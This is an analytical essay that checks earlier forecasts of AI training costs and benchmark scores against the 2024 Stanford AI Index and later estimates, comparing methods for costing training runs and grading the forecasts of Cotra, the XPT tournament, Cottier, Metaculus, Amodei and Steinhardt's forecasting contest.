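# The 2024 Stanford AI Index as a test of earlier AI forecasts

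## The 2024 AI Index and its estimates of training cost

The AI Index is a yearly statistical report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Its team, managed by the researcher Nestor Maslej, gathers figures from many outside sources on subjects including patents, conference attendance, test scores, investment and public opinion. The April 2024 edition, the "2024 Index", mostly covers 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Google announced Gemini Ultra. Both are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it.

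People had been forecasting the cost, abilities and pace of AI for years before the 2024 AI Index came out. The Index is a fair test of a forecast only if the forecaster and the Index defined the quantity in the same way, the measurement has a clear date, and the forecaster did not also do the measuring.

The dates of the data in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) are mostly fine. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the Index's data on individual models, supplied a snapshot of its database from January 1, 2024, although the counts of scientific publications stop at 2022. The definitions are less consistent. Footnotes explain that the supplier of the publication counts had changed its sources and methods since the previous edition, and that GitHub, the code-hosting site, had changed how it identifies AI projects. The Index team had also published some early estimates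 of training cost in the 2023 edition, and it brought in Epoch AI to make the 2024 estimates more reliable. That change would have partly determined the outcome of any bet made in mid-2023 on the Index's next figure for the most expensive model.

The 2024 AI Index draws on Epoch AI's work for its estimates of training cost. Epoch AI also publishes projections of training cost, so the Index is not an independent test of those projections.

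### Pricing a training run by the hour

A training run produces a model by using large numbers of specialised chips, for weeks or months, to adjust the model's internal numbers. Developers seldom disclose the cost. The 2024 Index's estimates are in inflation-adjusted dollars and cover only the final training run, not experiments or failed attempts.

| Model | Developer | Year | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
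| Transformer | Google | 2017 | $930 |
| BERT-Large | Google | 2018 | $3,300 |
| RoBERTa Large | Meta | 2019 | $160,000 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | $4.3 million |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 2021 | $6.4 million |
| LaMDA | Google | 2022 | $1.3 million |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | $12.4 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | $78 million |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | 2023 | $3.9 million |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | 2023 | $191 million |

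This list is a poor measure of how fast the cost of the most expensive training runs was rising. From the Transformer to Gemini Ultra, the cost rises about 200,000-fold in six and a half years, or between six and seven times a year. But the Transformer is on the list because nearly every later language model descends from its design, and it was cheap to train even by the standards of 2017.

Epoch AI started with its database of notable models and kept those released since September 2015 whose training used more computation than the median for a two-year window around their release. This left 138 models. Papers, press releases and technical reports gave enough detail to estimate a training cost for 48 of them. About two thirds of the large models of the period therefore have no estimate, and which ones do depends on what their developers chose to reveal.

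For each of the 48, the team then applied what can be called the cloud-price method:

*cost = price of renting one chip for one hour × number of chip-hours*

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The researchers found old rental prices on archived Amazon, Microsoft and Google web pages, and matched each model to the cloud company its developer most likely used. They used the price from about two months before training began. If that price was missing, they used the same chip's price from another date, and if that was missing too, another vendor's price.

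The AI Index estimates use the rental rate for customers who commit to three years, which is well below the price without a commitment. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, a follow-up study (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, May 2024), explains this choice. The researchers had asked cloud providers for quotes and learned that large customers can negotiate prices far below the published ones, so the three-year rate came closest to what a developer would pay, even on a shorter contract.

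GPT-4 can serve as an example, with illustrative inputs that may differ from Epoch AI's own entries for chips and hours. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, quoted a price of $1.36 an hour on Microsoft's cloud for the A100, the Nvidia chip that OpenAI probably used. At that price, the Index's estimate of $78 million would pay for roughly 58 million chip-hours. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Including the rest of the server multiplies that by 1.66, and including the network between servers multiplies it by another 1.23, for a total near $30,600 per chip. The $800 million estimate therefore implies about 26,000 chips, which would need about three months to complete 58 million chip-hours.

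The result is sensitive to the price. SemiAnalysis surveyed startups and other firms and arrived at a baseline of $1.50 an hour for large clusters. At that rate, the same three months would cost $86 million. The Index's chart gives GPT-4's cost as $78,352,034, which has far more digits than the estimate can justify.

### Pricing the same run by what the chips lose

The 2024 Index warned that some developers buy their hardware, so their true costs may differ from the cost of renting it. Cottier and colleagues tried to correct for this. Their study is not independent of the Index, which funded it with a grant. Its six authors, including Maslej, work at Epoch AI or Stanford (one lists both).

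Their preferred approach, the amortised-cost method, treats training as something that uses up part of the value of the chips. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out. The authors assumed a loss of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, in line with the historical improvement in what a dollar of chip can do, so a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year. They first worked out what each chip was still worth when training began, and then charged the run for the value lost while it lasted:

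*amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10*

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln 10, or about 0.32, is the yearly rate of loss. The estimate also includes the cost of electricity, which is the chip-hours multiplied by the power each chip draws in practice, an allowance for cooling, and the industrial price of electricity.

The earlier GPT-4 example can be used here too. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, so a three-month run would have begun that May, about 21 months after A100s became available to buyers. By then each chip's $30,600 share of the cluster was worth around $17,400. Three months of use reduced that value by about 8%, or $1,400 per chip, which comes to $37 million for 26,000 chips. A few million dollars of electricity brings the total to about $40 million, the figure Cottier and colleagues published. This agreement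 shows only that the published numbers are consistent with each other, as they should be if they all rest on the same estimate of chip-hours, and is not evidence that $40 million is right.

The amortised estimate for Gemini Ultra is $30 million, which reverses the order of the two models. Gemini Ultra costs almost two and a half times as much as GPT-4 in the 2024 Index, but a quarter less in the follow-up. Across all the models, the rental method gives estimates about twice as high on average as the amortised method. GPT-4 fits that pattern, but Gemini Ultra's estimate falls by a factor of more than six from the Index to the follow-up.

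Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPUs (tensor processing units), which outsiders can rent but have never been able to buy, so the chips have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues therefore made a low and a high estimate of their value. The low estimate takes the manufacturing cost of a comparable Nvidia product and scales it by performance. It leaves out Google's research spending and the extra expense of making chips in smaller numbers. The high estimate is the price an Nvidia chip of equal performance would sell for, which includes Nvidia's profit. For the TPU v4, the newest version they compared, the estimates are about $2,200 and $12,100. They used the geometric mean, roughly $5,200.

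That is a sensible way to handle two poor numbers, but their uncertainty carries over to the total. The 90% range for the amortised cost of a TPU-trained model runs from a fifth of the central estimate to five times it, or $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra. For models trained on GPUs, the range is 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. These ranges are too wide to show which of the two runs cost its developer more.

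The $191 million is roughly what an outsider would have paid Google to rent the same hardware for the same time, while the $30 million is a guess at what the run cost Google. Forecasts about the price of entry for a newcomer should be compared with the first figure, and forecasts about company spending with the second.

### Five prices for one model

Even the higher of these two figures for GPT-4 leaves out the smaller versions that developers train first, their experiments and any restarts. The team behind OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, put the project's total cost at about twice that of its largest run. For BLOOM, an openly developed model of similar size, 63% of the computation went into smaller models. From such cases, Cottier and colleagues concluded that a whole project uses between 1.2 and 4 times the computation of the final run, with a median of 2.2.

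Staff costs come on top of that. OpenAI credited 284 contributors on GPT-4 and Google credited 941 on Gemini. Cottier and colleagues put research staff, including their equity as well as salaries, at 29% to 49% of the full development cost for the four models they examined. To do this, they had to guess how much of each person's time went into the model, and this is the least certain part of the study. For three of the models, they assumed that each contributor spent between 5% and 80% of a full-time job on the work. For Gemini Ultra, they assumed a different workload for each type of contributor, and they concede that their staff estimate may still be too high.

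| What the figure counts | GPT-4 | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Value the chips lost in the final run, plus electricity | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Renting the same chip-hours | $78 million | AI Index |
| Value the chips lost over the whole project | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| "Training cost", without a definition | over $100 million | Sam Altman |
| Buying the hardware outright | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

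Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the only person in the table who could have seen the actual bills, but it is hard to know whether the remark covers the final run alone or the whole project. If it covers only the final run, both estimates are too low, the amortised one by a factor of at least 2.5. If it covers the project, there is no conflict. The study puts hardware at 47% to 64% of development cost, and dividing $90 million by those shares gives a total between about $140 million and $190 million, which is consistent with "over $100 million".

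Only a twentieth of the cluster's $800 million price counts as the cost of training GPT-4, because OpenAI's partner Microsoft could keep using the chips afterward. But a newcomer who wanted to own the same cluster would have had to pay the full $800 million, so that is the relevant figure for judging who could afford to compete.

Cottier and colleagues found only two models with independently known costs and computing resources against which to check their estimates. The training log of OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million. The cloud-price method gave $1.5 million, which is 25% too low, and the amortised method gave $700,000, which is 65% too low. For BLOOM, they inferred a true cost of about $1.2 million from the project's grant and the share of its energy used in the final run. The cloud-price estimate of $2 million was too high, and the amortised estimate of $0.8 million to $0.9 million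 was too low. Both projects were far smaller than GPT-4, so these checks provide little evidence about errors for the most expensive models, whose developers disclose least.

### Why the growth rate is sturdier than the levels

Cottier and colleagues measured growth only in frontier models, defined as those among the ten most compute-intensive at the time of release. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against release date. With the amortised method, cost has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. With cloud prices, the factor is 2.5, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.1. At either rate, costs double about every nine months.

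The growth rates are close because a method that doubles every estimate raises the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. An error that affects all models alike, such as using a rental price that always includes the cloud company's profit, therefore makes every individual estimate wrong but doesn't change the growth rate. Varying the depreciation rate from 0.10 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year changed cost estimates by 10% to 15% on average and hardly changed the growth rate.

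Both methods multiply the same chip-hours by different prices, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. If Epoch AI had systematically misjudged the chip-hours of recent models, the slopes of both lines would be wrong in the same direction, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

The estimated growth rate depends more on which models are included than on which price is used. Excluding every model trained on TPUs raised the growth in amortised cost to about 3 times a year, a statistically significant difference. The sample has also changed slightly over time. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary from June 2024, reported rates of 2.4 and 2.6 from 45 models, while the revised paper has 41. In April 2024, the month the Index came out, Epoch AI's director Jaime Sevilla told Fortune (2024) that costs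 were roughly tripling each year, since computation was growing fourfold and efficiency by 1.3 times.

The difference between growth of 2.4 times and 3 times a year compounds. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies cost by about 80 and the higher rate by 243. Any long-range projection therefore depends on which rate is used, including the study's extrapolation to a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027.

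### How outside estimates have fared since

Epoch AI still uses the cloud-price method and states its uncertainty. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model released in 2025, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a training run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends together gives about $130 million, and the high ends about $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the range reflects what outsiders know more fairly than a single figure to the nearest dollar.

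Developers have occasionally corrected such guesses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told one writer after publication that Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a model trained with 10^26 operations and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (writer's note, reproduced in Willison, 2025).

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer made a broader correction. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stated that public estimates of the training compute of the company's models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, noted that this was far below what outsiders had assumed. Kaplan added that many of the models used "considerably less", as quoted in backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's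 Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. There, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates, halved an earlier guess for one generation of Claude models, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Nesov also pointed out that because Kaplan wrote "most", the largest models may have used more than 10^26 operations.

When a developer does not disclose its chip-hours, estimators often estimate them by dividing the total number of operations by the speed of the chips, so a fourfold overestimate of operations leads to a fourfold overestimate of cost. A company can still have a large budget even if its final training run is smaller than estimated. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

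Lowering the 2024 Index's figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra on this basis would be rash, because Anthropic was talking about its own models, most of them from 2026, and gave no model-by-model numbers from which to calculate the size of the error. The only insider remark on record about GPT-4's cost, Altman's, puts it above the Index's estimate, and both methods gave figures for OPT-175B that were too low.

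## Forecasts of training cost compared with the estimates

Between 2020 and 2023, several forecasters predicted the dollar cost of the most expensive future training runs. Graders have published assessments of only two of these sets of forecasts, using data from Epoch AI, as the Index did. Where no grader is named, the comparisons below are simple arithmetic on published estimates.

### Cotra's milestones for 2020 to 2025

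In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used a "biological anchors" model to estimate when developers could afford to train AI that would transform the economy. The model required a forecast of spending on training. Cotra thought it "quite likely" that someone would complete a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. For 2025, Cotra forecast $1 billion, with $300 million as a conservative alternative.

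*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists Cotra's reasons for forecasting a $1 billion training run by 2025. The forecast was consistent with OpenAI's 2018 observation that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every three to four months, and companies like Google could afford such a run. Cotra also thought the field was exciting enough for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that earned little. The forecasts also covered secret runs, which Cotra expected to be larger than published ones.

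No model on the Index's list reached the first two milestones in time. GPT-3, at $4.3 million, cost about a fifth of the 2020 forecast, and Megatron-Turing NLG, at $6.4 million, cost about a twelfth of the 2021 forecast. The amortised-cost method usually gives lower estimates, which would make the misses larger. If secret runs cost two to eight times as much as the largest published run, they cost $9 million to $34 million in 2020, which could have met the first forecast. The same multiples give $13 million to $51 million for 2021, still short of the $80 million forecast.

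The choice of method matters more for how late the second milestone was. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about eight months after the deadline, and the run cost $78 million at cloud prices, just short of Cotra's $80 million. On amortised cost, neither GPT-4 nor Gemini Ultra reached $80 million.

Cotra's $1 billion figure was also too high. According to Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training*, the highest estimate in the 2025 edition of the AI Index was $192 million, still for Gemini Ultra. GPT-4.5, from early 2025, is a better candidate for a $1 billion model, but estimates of its training cost range from $130 million to $1.2 billion, and only the very top of that range would reach Cotra's figure.

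Yet Cotra's growth rate was close to later measurements, and most of the error came from the starting point. The forecast rose from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion at the start of 2025, a factor of 50 in four years, or about 2.7 per year. Cottier and colleagues later measured 2.4 or 2.5 per year, depending on the method. If Cotra had started from GPT-3's $4.3 million and used the same growth rate, the forecast for 2025 would have been $215 million.

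The two published gradings differ partly because Hadshar compared dollar amounts and Scott Alexander compared yearly growth, which a forecaster can get right while missing every dollar milestone. In July 2023 Hadshar compared the $1 billion forecast with Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run so far and found a gap of more than a factor of ten, but left the verdict open because 2025 had not arrived. In 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judged Cotra "pretty close" on willingness to spend, using figures that John Crox had taken from Epoch AI for a report card on a later version of the model.

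### The tournament forecasts of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had proven accurate in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts. One question asked how much someone would spend on computation in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The median forecast among the 30 or so superforecasters who answered was $35 million. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives the experts' median as $60 million, but fewer than 20 experts answered, and only five to seven of them specialised in AI.

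Most of the low forecasts were current costs multiplied by a modest factor. One team wrote that training cost "seems to have been stuck in the $10M figure" for years, noting that AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, and PaLM, from 2022, had cost roughly the same. Another fairly criticized the trend that Cotra had cited, which implied a run costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion in 2021, although GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. The teams also mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google, and a DeepMind result suggesting that developers lacked the text to train much larger models. Hadshar records that one team concluded from this result that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from earlier in 2022.

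Other participants correctly expected competition between rich companies to push spending up. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 two months before the tournament closed. Hadshar noted that if GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train, as Epoch AI estimated at the time, the superforecasters' forecast for the end of 2024 was already too low when they submitted it.

How badly the forecasts missed depends on the method:

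| Estimate | Relative to superforecasters' $35 million | Relative to experts' $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, cloud price ($191 million) | 5.5 times | 3.2 times |
| GPT-4, cloud price ($78 million) | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| GPT-4, amortised ($40 million) | 1.1 times | 0.7 times |

The superforecasters were too low under both methods. The experts were too low at cloud prices and probably too low on amortised cost. In the bottom row, the superforecasters look nearly right and the experts too high because the row includes no models released after 2023, and the question ran for another year. The 2025 Index estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, cost about $170 million to train at cloud prices. Cloud prices give roughly double the amortised cost on average, so its amortised cost was perhaps $85 million. That is above both medians, and above $70 million,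 the median of the superforecasters' 95th-percentile answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament and worked with Hadshar on both posts, has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The summary in its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* discusses AI benchmarks at length but does not mention the spending question. Hadshar's early grading is therefore the closest available to an assessment by the organisers, and it predates the Index.

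Hadshar had also left open whether Cotra or the superforecasters would be closer. If the outcome is taken as $192 million, they were about equally far off, with Cotra too high by a factor of 5.2 and the superforecasters too low by a factor of 5.5. On amortised costs, the superforecasters were closer if Llama 3.1 was the most expensive run of 2024. Cotra does better if there was a more expensive secret run.

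### Cottier's forecast for 2025

Ben Cottier, who later led the follow-up to the Index's cost estimates, made a forecast in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* in January 2023. He estimated that Google's Minerva, the most expensive training run known at the time, cost $3.27 million. This low figure comes from a third method, which spreads the purchase price of the chips over an assumed working life of two years.

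Across 124 systems, training cost had grown by about 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly tripled annually (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten). For the 25 largest systems since late 2015, it had grown by only 0.2 orders of magnitude, or 1.6 times, a year. Cottier expected the faster growth to slow and suspected that the individual estimates were too low. Relying partly on intuition, Cottier forecast a cost of $380 million for 2025, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion, followed by growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Cottier's "independent impression", formed before deferring to other people's opinions, was $200 million, with growth of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year.

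Both figures for 2025 have held up well. The geometric mean of the lowest and highest estimates for GPT-4.5 is about $390 million at cloud prices, close to Cottier's main forecast. Halving it for amortised cost gives about $195 million, close to the independent impression. This agreement is partly luck, since the highest estimate is nine times the lowest and the middle of that range is no more likely to be right than other values in it. The forecast interval was also so wide that the true cost was likely to fall inside it. Still, Cottier's forecast for two years ahead was more than 100 times the highest known cost, and it was much more accurate than the tournament's forecasts, which used modest multipliers.

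Cottier's forecast of the growth rate looks worse. Using frontier models up to 2023, Cottier and colleagues later measured growth of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year with the amortised method, almost twice the rate Cottier had forecast from 2025 onward. This doesn't refute the forecast, because growth could still slow after 2025, but it does weaken one of the reasons for expecting a slowdown. The earlier sample of large systems included AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, game-playing programs that were extraordinarily expensive for 2017, and Cottier acknowledged that such early outliers flattened the trend. The tournament team that compared AlphaZero with PaLM made a similar mistake. A trend measured from DeepMind's game-playing programs would have shown several years of stagnation, even though the cost of language models was rising quickly.

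The two growth rates take several years to produce clearly different costs. Growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from $380 million in 2025 gives about $950 million at the start of 2027. Growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's amortised $40 million in March 2023 gives about $1.1 billion on the same date. By the start of 2030 the first path reaches $3.8 billion and the second about $15 billion, so Cottier's growth rate has yet to be properly tested.

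### A crowd forecast from mid-2023

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast numbers and events, opened the question *What will the most expensive AI training run be* in June 2023. The question covers several years, and the result for one of them was $178 million. The forecasters' median was $127.7 million, and the middle half of their combined distribution ran from about $60 million to $214 million.

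The question probably covers 2023, because its result already appeared on *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, a Metaculus page inviting predictions before January 1, 2025. A question about 2024 would normally still have been open then. It is unclear why Metaculus arrived at $178 million when the Index gives $191 million for Gemini Ultra. The $13 million difference hardly affects the verdict, since both figures are above the forecast's median and inside its middle half.

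Changing the method of estimating cost matters much more. On amortised cost, the most expensive known training run from that year was GPT-4's, at $40 million. This is below the middle half of the forecasts, and the crowd's forecast was too high by a factor of three. Only 17 people had forecast this part of the question.

### Amodei's billion-dollar models

The boldest forecast came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In August 2023 he expected models costing over $1 billion to appear in 2024, and said that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model," according to *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024).

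As forecasts of the cost of a final training run, both were far too high. The 2025 Index lists no model above $192 million, and even the top of the range for GPT-4.5 is barely over $1 billion. Amortised costs would be lower still. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, also cost far less than the forecast. By Josh You's figures, fourfold yearly growth from 2023 would put Anthropic's entire 2025 spending on compute and infrastructure at about $7 billion, which suggests the same conclusion.

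Amodei's forecast was roughly right as an extrapolation if "a $10 billion model" meant a model trained on a $10 billion cluster. Cottier and colleagues found that the purchase price of the hardware behind frontier models was growing 2.5 times a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-4's $800 million, the price passes $2 billion in 2024 and reaches about $10 billion at the end of 2025. But Cottier and colleagues took Amodei to mean the cost of the training run, which is the more natural reading of a price for a model.

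Their own projection, made in 2024, was more cautious, with a training run reaching an amortised cost of $1 billion by the start of 2027. GPT-4.5 was roughly on this trend, which implies a cost of about $220 million at its release date, compared with the roughly $195 million suggested above. As of early December 2026, however, there is little public evidence of a billion-dollar run.

The best recent evidence is Kaplan's ceiling of 10^26 operations for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in training. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost between $100 million and $210 million to rent at the prices Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5. Most of those models therefore probably cost far less than the projection, although Anthropic's largest, or a model from OpenAI or Google,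 could have cost more. The projection looks likely to fail based on public information, but a company could have met it without disclosing the cost.

Spending could still catch up. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that investment and training computation can keep growing exponentially until the end of the decade, barring a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, or shortages of chips or energy.

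### The falling cost of matching an older model

All of these forecasts were about the most expensive training run of the day. While that cost has risen, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has fallen. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported a training cost of about $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, a model released in December 2024 that performs at least as well as the original GPT-4. Voronoi notes that the figure is disputed. The figure covers only the rental value of the chips in the final run, so it should be compared with the Index's $78 million for GPT-4. That is a thirteenfold drop in the 21 months between the two releases.

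The dispute is partly about which costs the $6 million leaves out. Cottier and colleagues' multiplier for a whole project, 1.2 to 4, would raise the total to between $7 million and $24 million. Even $24 million, which includes experiments, is less than a third of the cost of GPT-4's final run alone. DeepSeek could also learn from several years of other developers' published work, which reduced its own costs but not the cost of the original discoveries.

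A prediction that "training costs will fall" can thus be right about matching GPT-4 but wrong about building the best model available. A prediction of a hundredfold fall within 18 months would have been wrong about both. The price of using a trained model also fell. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token (a word or part of a word) for equal performance dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

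Cotra and the superforecasters both underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given ability every two to three and a half years. This estimate was based mainly on a study of image recognition that had found a halving every 16 months, but Cotra lengthened the time because progress on such a narrow, well-defined task seemed likely to be unusually fast. Astral Codex Ten gives Epoch AI's later estimate as a threefold gain every year, which means a halving in under eight months. Alexander attributes the faster progress to frontier models having far more room to improve than image recognition, which was by then an easy task with most of the simple improvements already made. Cotra had admitted to spending less time on this input than on any other major part of the forecasting model.

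The superforecasters' answers about image recognition implied that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 1.6 years, which is faster than Cotra's rate. But they expected the price of computation to halve only every 4.1 years, against Cotra's 2.5, so the differences nearly cancel out. Both sets of rates were meant for slightly later years. Applied to the 21 months after GPT-4's release, with Cotra's fastest rate for algorithms, they lower GPT-4's estimated training cost from $78 million to about $26 million or $27 million. That is still more than four times what DeepSeek reported.

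## Forecasts of benchmark scores compared with the 2023 results

Benchmark scores are easier to check than training costs because developers publish them. The 2024 AI Index plots each year's best AI score on nine benchmarks as a percentage of a human baseline. AI systems passed the baseline in image classification in 2015, basic reading comprehension in 2017 and visual reasoning in 2020. At the end of 2023, they still trailed in competition mathematics and in visual commonsense reasoning, where a model answers a question about a picture and picks the right reason for the answer.

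Many older benchmarks were saturated, meaning that top scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another. The AI Index team listed fifteen benchmarks it had dropped. The best score had risen since 2022 on only three of them, by at most 1.9%. The team added eighteen benchmarks, though top scores on a few of these were already near the maximum. Systems built on GPT-4 scored 97% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 96.3% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. SWE-bench, which requires a model to fix real faults in published software, was much harder. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 4.8% of its problems.

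Most of the forecasts concern two benchmarks. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. MATH consists of 12,500 free-response problems from mathematics competitions. The best MMLU score rose from 75.2% in 2022 to 90.0% in 2023, when Gemini Ultra became the first model to beat the human baseline of 89.8%. The best MATH score was 6.9% in 2021, 50.3% in mid-2022 and 84.3% in 2023, compared with a human baseline of 90%.

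Both baselines represent high scorers rather than typical people. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, the MMLU figure corresponds to the 95th percentile of human test-takers in each subject. MATH's creators tested it on computer science students, who scored between 40% and 90%, so the 90% baseline is the top of that range.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any model would have on benchmarks including MMLU and MATH on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The outcome was the highest score reported in a published paper or an official lab statement. A public leaderboard settled doubtful cases for MMLU, and Steinhardt settled them for MATH. A parallel Metaculus question, *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, had the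 same rules, and neither platform used the Index to decide outcomes.

| Benchmark and date | Crowd forecast, 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| MATH, June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, graded the forecasts for the first deadline and found that both results were above the crowd's 90% intervals. The forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than they did. However, they overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the model, forecasting a score of 70.4% when the best system scored 66.6%.

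The 2022 forecast for MATH, 12.7%, turned out too low only because of a paper that came out on the day of the deadline, June 30, 2022. In that paper, Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, set the record of 50.3%. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if the paper had come out a day later. The comparisons at later deadlines depend less on timing, since the 2023 score was more than three times the forecast.

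Flaws in the contest explain only part of the miss. The average payout was about $80 per benchmark, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, commented under Steinhardt's post that without the limit, the MMLU result might have fallen inside Lifland's interval, but the MATH result would very likely still have been above the 95th percentile of Lifland's forecast. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. That forecast was for 2026 and gave only about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score above 50.3%.

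The crowd's forecast path had the best MATH score reaching 50.3% around May 2025, but a model reached that level almost three years earlier. Steinhardt thought the same path was consistent with 80% by about 2028. The 84.3% score in the Index dates from August 2023, roughly five years early if it counts, which is disputed (discussed below).

Forecasts made a year later, in 2022, were much closer to the results. In July 2022 the Metaculus crowd expected 88% on MMLU by June 2024 and 93% by June 2025. Linear interpolation between those forecasts gives 90% around November 2024, about eleven months after Google announced Gemini Ultra's score. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) also graded personal forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result, GPT-4's 86.4%, was at the 66th.

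Hypermind's forecasters were again far off on MMLU. In July 2022, their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that a model combining the strengths of two existing ones would already score 74.2%.

### How the rules change the scores

The Index's 84.3% on MATH came from a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In early 2022, a comment on the main Metaculus question about MATH had ruled out calculators, on the grounds that a program can try a thousand candidate answers and keep the one that works, which no longer tests problem-solving. The same reasoning appeared in the discussion under Steinhardt's 2023 post. The people whose scores set the human baseline also had no calculators.

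Without code, the best score in June 2023 was 69.6%. The same paper reported a score about ten points higher using a better method of choosing among the model's answers, but Steinhardt disqualified that result because the method had used forbidden training data. The best score was therefore about 6 points below the human baseline by the Index's figure and 20 points below by the contest's. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), the Metaculus question with the calculator dispute, resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025. Even on the strict reading, MATH scores passed 80% at least three years earlier than the crowd forecast in 2021.

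Gemini Ultra's MMLU score has a similar problem. Google's technical report on Gemini gives a score of 90.0%, using a procedure in which the model writes 32 worked answers to each question. The majority answer counts if enough of them agree, and otherwise the model's single most likely answer counts. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the more usual method, which puts five solved examples in the prompt and takes one answer. That is below both the human baseline and GPT-4's 86.4% with five examples. GPT-4 scored 87.3% with Google's procedure.

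The choice of prompt raised Gemini Ultra's score by more than six points, while its margin over the human baseline was 0.2 points. The contest's rules allowed any prompting method, so 90.0% is the right score to compare with a forecast. However, that score is weak evidence that AI had overtaken human experts on MMLU in 2023.

### The tournament's benchmark questions

Participants in the XPT, the 2022 tournament whose cost forecasts were also too low, predicted what the best benchmark scores would be for 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes. The QuALITY benchmark consists of questions about long passages of text.

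| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages are 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. I would treat the four results as closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because the same general improvement in language models produced them all.

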